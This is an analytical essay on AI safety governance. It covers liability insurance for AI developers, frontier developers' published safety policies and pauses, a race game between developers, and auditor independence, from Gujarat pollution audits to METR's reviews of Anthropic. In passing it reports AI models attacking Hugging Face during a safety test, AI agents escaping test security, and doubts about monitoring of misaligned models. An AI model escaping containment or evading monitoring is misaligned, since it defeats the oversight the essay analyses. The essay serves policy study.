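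On February 11, 2026, the voice-software company ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first to have a live insurance policy based on an AIUC-1 certificate. It said its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company did not disclose the insurer, the premium or the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how much money the insurer has at stake or whether good test results earned a discount.

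Other cover includes Munich Re's insurance of AI model performance, offered since 2018, and policies against chatbot errors backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, as the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) notes in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Older policies may also cover AI losses because they don't exclude them.

Insurers are starting to close that gap. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most insurers use, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. Verisk defines generative AI to include any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code (Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" AI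 exclusion in policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

As of July 2026, nobody knew how many insurers would use these clauses. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal (2026) expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge for AI risk instead of excluding it. Regulators had approved over 41 per cent of the filings and rejected fewer than 1 per cent, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

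An exclusion that applies no matter how carefully a company tests its AI gives the company no reason to test. It could still help standards indirectly, by leading companies to buy cover from specialist insurers that do ask for tests.

Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, already cannot buy enough cover. Insurers told him they might offer a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

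### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

Weil's essay, published on July 29, 2026, responds to proposals for licensed private verifiers that developers would choose and pay. Such a verifier would lose customers by being strict, but would lose little if a model it approved through leniency later caused harm. Weil would instead legally require developers to carry liability insurance and have the insurers do the verifying.

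An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates a developer's risk, and loses the customer if it overestimates it. Its capital is at risk throughout the policy, so it has a reason to keep checking. It could hire the same specialists as a verifier, or pay an outside testing firm, which would then have a client that loses money if the test is wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge any models.

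Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers originally financed. Weil thinks it works today because people who buy appliances want to protect themselves, whereas a rogue AI model could attack a company that never bought it. He prefers the example of American car insurers, who fund a body that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurer pays when a car hits a pedestrian, even though the pedestrian did not choose the car.

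The developer would still choose its insurer, and in cyber insurance that choice led insurers to check their customers only lightly. Weil responds that a careless insurer loses money, but cyber insurers remained profitable because they could rely on averages across many customers. An insurer with five AI developers as customers cannot do that, so it would have more reason to examine each one closely. Large developers could also escape outside scrutiny by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, known as a captive. Trout would not let captives satisfy an insurance requirement.

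### Little data and shared failures

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price AI risks well, because companies need not report most incidents and the technology changes quickly. Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer coverage, not an exact probability. Insurers covered satellites before they had any record of satellite losses. For AI, they could consider a model's training compute, its test results and how widely people use it, and charge more where evidence is limited. Developers could then lower their premiums by showing insurers more evidence. Policies would last a year, and insurers would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run.

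Insurers can probably name a price, then, but they can use it to reward the right precautions only if they know which ones work. If the $50,000 control in fact cuts the chance of a loss only from 2 to 1.9 per cent, it saves $10,000 a year, and an insurer that demands it wastes its customer's money. Trout notes that attacking a live AI system to see how it fails is quite cheap, whereas nobody could do the same to a nuclear plant. Such tests should help more with common failures than with rare ones.

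Shared failures are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying $50 million or more is only about 0.3 per cent. But if all 100 customers rely on the same AI model and suffer losses only when it fails, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $1 billion. Cyber insurers, whose customers depend on the same few cloud companies, responded by limiting cover and excluding some large attacks.

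Weil does not address shared failures directly. A limit on a developer's policy would cap the insurer's loss on that policy, but the same insurer might also cover many businesses that use the developer's model.

### Losses too large to insure

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $200 billion and the developer's insurer would owe at most $2 billion. A control that cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent would be worth $200 million a year to society but at most $2 million to the insurer. If the control cost $50 million, the insurer would not demand it.

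Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect such extreme risks, because insurers would be judgment-proof too. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums leave out. He also suggests three ways to extend liability:

- Every frontier developer could pay a share of a catastrophe that any of them caused, as American reactor operators must after a nuclear accident.
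- The government could cover losses above a certain level, as it does for terrorism.
- Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the disaster that almost happened.

Sharing the cost would give Alder and Birch, the developers that ran the pathogen test, a strong reason to object when Cedar skipped it. A government backstop would pay victims but could make developers less careful unless the government charged riskier developers more. Punitive damages depend on someone proving that a near miss happened, and the developer would have good reason to hide it.

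Weil also argues that many precautions guard against both ordinary and extreme losses. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which weak safeguards and poor containment caused a limited incident. The same weaknesses could contribute to a much worse one. The argument is convincing for security and monitoring but less so for the pathogen test, which would do little to reduce everyday claims about bad advice or mistaken refunds.

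Trout is more hopeful about how insurers handle catastrophic risks. He argues that they work hardest on very large risks they knowingly cover, because learning from losses would be too expensive. They do badly with dangers they have not imagined, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. His argument supports high policy limits, but a high limit does not give an insurer a reason to care about losses above it.

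### Harms for which no one is liable

Liability insurance pays only when somebody is liable. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make this point against the idea that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs they cause. In an example from Schwarcz and Wolff, a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, and the victim may never find out that AI played a part. If so, no claim reaches the developer's insurer, so the insurer has no reason to pay for a control that would have prevented the attack.

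Weil would keep developers legally liable instead of giving them immunity in return for a certificate, but he offers no remedy for harms that nobody can trace to a developer. Insurance also does little about harms that affect many people slightly or appear decades later, as asbestos diseases did.

The type of liability affects the standards insurers write. If a company is liable only when it was careless, courts usually compare its conduct with normal industry practice. Trout observes that an insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping standards low, because a better standard would make its other customers look careless. Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, would remove that incentive.

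### A mutual for AI developers

Even strict liability would not lead companies to pay for research that helps every developer. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author is otherwise optimistic about liability, describes it as a poor tool for funding safety research.

Trout proposes a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers. The law would require them to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. The mutual could collect the $2.4 million for the testing standard through premiums, at $240,000 from each of ten developers. No developer could save money by staying out, as it could with voluntary pledges and dues. The federal McCarran-Ferguson Act protects insurers from much of antitrust law, but not if they organise a boycott, so the mutual could not arbitrarily turn away a new competitor.

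The developers would again pay for their own inspectors, but each would also have to help pay for the others' accidents. If they refused to form a mutual, Trout would want the government to require insurers to set up a pool like the nuclear one, which would probably charge more. He doubts that enough developers would buy such cover voluntarily, because the most confident are likely to see the least need for it.

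## AI developers' published safety policies and their adoption by rivals

Leading AI developers already write their own safety rules and publish them for free, with no insurer or association paying for the work. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. Anthropic has said such rules should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", so it evidently hopes rivals will copy them.

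### Why a developer gives its rules away

A developer makes its money by selling models, so it can profit from a good safety rule without charging anyone for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how this works in recruitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026). He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and thinks that customers and journalists can apply similar pressure.

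Amodei is describing his own company, and he gives no figures. The recruiting advantage is probably temporary, because a practice stops attracting recruits once every developer has adopted it. He also admits that a leading company has the most influence over its rivals, but that its lead speeds up the race.

A published rule may also influence later law, since legislators can start from what a company already does. Earlier in the autumn, Amodei had promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and the White House accord of September 2026 encouraged similar steps across the industry, though this sequence does not prove that one caused the other. As with Alder's pathogen test, a developer also loses less by restraining itself if its rivals do the same.

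### How the policies spread

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) all use capability thresholds. If a model can do some specified dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the general idea in 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, and Anthropic credited METR with inspiring its policy. METR is funded by donations, so philanthropists paid for part of a rule that some very rich companies then used for free.

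In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies. They agreed to state the level at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published a policy or a draft. It found that the policies had much in common, including thresholds, protection against model theft, and conditions for halting deployment or development.

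Copying is only one possible reason the companies published similar safety policies so quickly. OpenAI's framework appeared only three months after Anthropic's policy, and both companies could draw on METR's ideas, so OpenAI did not need to copy Anthropic. After the Seoul summit, a company that published a policy was also keeping a promise to governments. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so new frameworks there are poor evidence of voluntary adoption. Voluntary adoption was also incomplete. By METR's count, eight of the 20 companies that made the Seoul promise had published nothing, although the deadline was February 2025.

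### What three policies require

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with the frameworks that OpenAI published in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Help with known or new chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | "High" and "Critical" abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, among others |
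| Required safeguards | Filters, access controls and security for the model; a public risk report every three to six months | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development as well at "Critical" | Security suited to the level, and a written case that the model is safe enough to release |
| Conditions for pausing | Promised only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards | Development stops at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | General release waits until the company accepts the safety case |

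The policies differ less in their thresholds than in what happens when a model reaches one. The thresholds also leave a good deal to judgement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, so a rival that copied the February text would now have an outdated version. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

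### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's original policy required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

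Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In October 2024 it doubled the time allowed between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also stopped naming the tests in advance, since its most accurate tests changed too often. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its current security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time.

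Anthropic had a reason for each change, and several fit the earlier argument that detailed rules about AI quickly become outdated. But the changes also made the policy easier to satisfy, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic made a given change to correct the policy or to relax its commitments.

The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic said that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

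*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. The company moved some future safeguards, including security strong enough to resist very capable attackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic (2026) promised more transparency about its decisions. Its new risk reports must acknowledge significant risks from its models even where the company thinks they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

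Critics were more concerned about the broken promise. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him outright, more than a dozen times, that it had. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot make. This is a serious problem for a policy meant to be copied, because rivals can also learn from Anthropic's decision to amend it.

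### Copying the text and paying to follow it

A company could probably adapt Anthropic's text in a few weeks. It could include every element on METR's list and set a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach for years. The expense begins when a model approaches or crosses a threshold.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives some idea of the burden. The July breach at Hugging Face had begun as a safety test of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had also found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the company's response on August 18. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models for two weeks, according to Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Its largest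 planned run remained on hold after that.

OpenAI also began monitoring more of its training, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. At that rate, a developer spending $1 billion on such computing would pay another $200 million to monitor it, far more than it costs to write a policy. The pause also came at a bad time commercially. Liu reports that some investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth, and that its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter.

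### Restraint by one developer or two

Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to hold back their next model until its safeguards are ready. The figures here are invented. A developer that races instead of waiting adds $3 billion to the expected disaster costs of each company. If only one races, it gains $2 billion of business, and the other loses $4 billion because some of its staff and investors leave along with its customers.

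| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | Alder 0, Birch 0 | Alder −7, Birch −1 |
| Alder races | Alder −1, Birch −7 | Alder −6, Birch −6 |

Alder and Birch both do best if both hold back. But if Alder expects Birch to race, it would rather race too and lose $6 billion than hold back and lose $7 billion. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. With these figures, Alder should hold back only if it thinks Birch is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Birch can raise Alder's confidence by publicly promising to hold back, but lowers it if it breaks that promise.

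Assurance that the other developer will hold back would not be enough if racing alone brought in $4 billion of business instead of $2 billion. The lone racer would then come out $1 billion ahead, and each developer would do better by racing whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than $1 billion for racing would make holding back the better choice in both versions. In the original version, reducing the cost of being left behind to less than $3 billion would also work, because Alder would then hold back even if it expected Birch to race.

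Assurance becomes harder as the number of developers grows. If Alder is 90 per cent sure that each of nine rivals will hold back, and the rivals decide independently, it can be only 39 per cent sure that all nine will.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

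A developer may also race because it trusts itself more than its rivals. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) supposes that rapid development has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and 60 per cent if somebody else does. If those numbers are right, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But every developer can assume that it is the safest, and they cannot all be right.

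### How the policies treat a competitor that does not comply

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adherence might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar rules.

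Anthropic's current policy sets out what it will do in three situations, the first two of which concern models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay if necessary.
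- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The promise to match careful competitors suits an assurance game, because each developer that makes it gives the others a reason to hold back. But keeping the promise depends on evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic admits it will often lack this evidence. A single secretive rival could make the promise ineffective. The promise to delay while in the lead also lapses when a rival catches up, whether or not that rival is careful.

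These clauses reduce a careful developer's losses by letting it do less, but none of them discourages a careless competitor from racing, as a penalty would. Anthropic does say that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, so it could show restraint that the policy does not require.

### Amodei's announcement of November 2026

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable ones. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical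 employees moved from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on safety. Its median estimate, reported by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Both could be true, since six weeks may matter to a company trying to launch first, while research continues during the delay and recovers most of the lost time.

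The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to each new model. Two estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development.

| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
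| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The first two figures come from Lifland and assume the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The others come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which explains that researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

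Anthropic has accepted a wait of 14 days on its own, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on every frontier developer. This gap is to be expected in an assurance game, but critics see it as a sign of how little voluntary restraint can achieve. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would lead to the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits themselves would total 84 days.

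The delay to pretraining is also hard to verify from outside. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway. Moving 100 people is harder to explain that way. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's price is weak evidence of the long-term cost, but it does not suggest that investors expected a company that slowed down to fall far behind.

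OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down. Altman had already supported a slower pace in September and accepted that it would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

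OpenAI's own pauses should not be counted as copies of Anthropic's. The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and came before either of Amodei's essays on pacing. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped again in September because its improved test security had failed. Anthropic, by contrast, said that no incident had prompted its delay. The two companies may have been reacting to the same dangers more than to each other.

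Agreeing on a common rule is much harder and needs more than two companies. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to agree. Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland and his colleagues would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. They think that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

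### Whether voluntary rules ward off regulation

Published policies may also serve developers' own interests. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that voluntary safety work can steer governments away from binding rules. Developers describe the science of testing AI as "nascent", which suggests that legislators should wait. In 2024, for example, Amodei wrote in Anthropic's response to a proposed California law that the immaturity of testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Developers' promises to add safeguards at certain thresholds also present them as experts who can govern themselves.

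Yew and Judge argue that a measure can protect the public and also help a company avoid regulation, so legislators should consider both effects. They do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are necessarily insincere. Amodei's argument had some merit, given how often Anthropic has since had to replace its own tests, but it was also convenient for a company facing a new law.

Anthropic's position has since changed considerably. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic notes that it supported several state laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices, but argues that transparency "alone is no longer sufficient". It opposes any federal law that would override state laws with weaker rules. Amodei also argues, in the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency laws are not enough. By November he wanted the government to be able to block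 a dangerous model's release, or even its training.

This support for regulation has attracted the opposite criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic wants rules that suit itself. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is evidence against both charges, because it is far stricter than Anthropic's current practice. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation, or to turn its existing habits into law, would have little reason to propose it. Still, the proposal commits Anthropic to almost nothing until a legislature adopts it, and Anthropic cannot answer for other developers.

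California's law partly supports Yew and Judge's concern, because it lets developers decide most of what their frameworks say. A precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one, so lawyers may advise developers to promise less, as they may advise vendors facing strict arbitration.

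## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A safety policy restrains a developer only if somebody checks whether the developer follows it. In most industries an outside auditor does this, but the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five more years. The auditor then discovers that the developer skipped a required test. Reporting this would probably lose it the client and $5 million in future profit. Leaving the finding out costs the auditor nothing unless somebody else uncovers it, and may attract other developers who want a lenient auditor.

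### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire a certified private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and can lose its certificate for a false report. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

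Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants that were subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, picked at random, entered a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

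- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

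The engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29 per cent of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a narrow pass attracts less suspicion than a very low reading.

Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the pool paid them. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from better auditors.

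The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Without the lottery, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. The lottery, in turn, would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. The trial also ran for only two years, and roughly 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit report under either system.

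### Credit ratings and reputation

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold investors collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle many loans or bonds into a single investment. The seller chose and paid the agency that rated how safe the CDO was. John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They found that before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the CDOs that a leading agency had rated AAA, its top grade, met only the agency's own default standard for AA, the next grade down.

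That figure shows that the ratings were too generous, but not that the fees were the cause. Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the rated companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Defenders of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors reply that an auditor's approval is worth buying only while other people trust it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron, and its collapse showed other auditors that losing their reputation could destroy their business.

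Reputation can discipline auditors, but it works much better when somebody checks their work. In the earlier example, suppose exposure would cost the auditor $40 million in lost business. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, its expected loss is $2 million, less than the $5 million it keeps by staying silent. Honest reporting would be the better choice only if that chance exceeded 12.5 per cent. If a second team repeated one audit in five and always found the omission, the total chance of exposure would rise to 24 per cent and the expected loss to $9.6 million, which exceeds the gain from silence.

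It also matters whose good opinion the auditor needs. In Gujarat the customers were the plants, so a reputation for leniency was an advantage.

American reforms before 2013 left most of this arrangement in place. After Enron, Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to charge for their ratings upfront. An agency that has already been paid has less reason to give a favorable rating, but it still wants to be hired again.

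### Who evaluates frontier models

Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside evaluators into their offices in the autumn of 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, the non-profit whose ideas inspired Anthropic's safety policy, was getting "employee-like access". Six METR employees have desks, Anthropic equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

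Anthropic does not pay METR. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR would therefore lose no fee by criticising Anthropic, but it could lose its access and then have much less to report.

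SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify an accountant.

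*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and that one of the lead outside investigators is married to a man who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies answer that their research community has always been small, and that former employees are well suited to judging models.

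Evaluators also need close contact with the company to do their job. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that even a million documents are useless to an auditor who cannot talk to the staff. But he warned that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks start to see the staff as friends. A short posting followed by a ban on returning to the same company would limit this, but evaluators would have to leave just as they begin to understand the company's systems.

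OpenAI has a narrower arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site and review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but considers the four assessors credible and hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger.

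### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of July 15. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Risk Report* (2026) bases this estimate on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably stop most of the harm they might attempt.

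On October 20, METR published its review of these claims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the new employee-like access. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

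The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders learned something important from the review, but they cannot check METR's conclusion because they cannot see the examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and did neither. It gave up the veto in its newer agreement with METR. It can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

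For its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published November 5, 2026), METR used much more non-public information to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions meant that METR could publish a smaller share of the important evidence even though it had seen more.

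METR was still free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that such risks were very low.

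METR has publicly contradicted its host more than once, which suggests it is less lenient than the auditors in Gujarat. But the Gujarat researchers could measure leniency because a second team repeated the auditors' readings, and no second team has repeated METR's assessments in the same way.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic |
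| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Donors and public bodies |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, rarely | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | Readers of its published reports |
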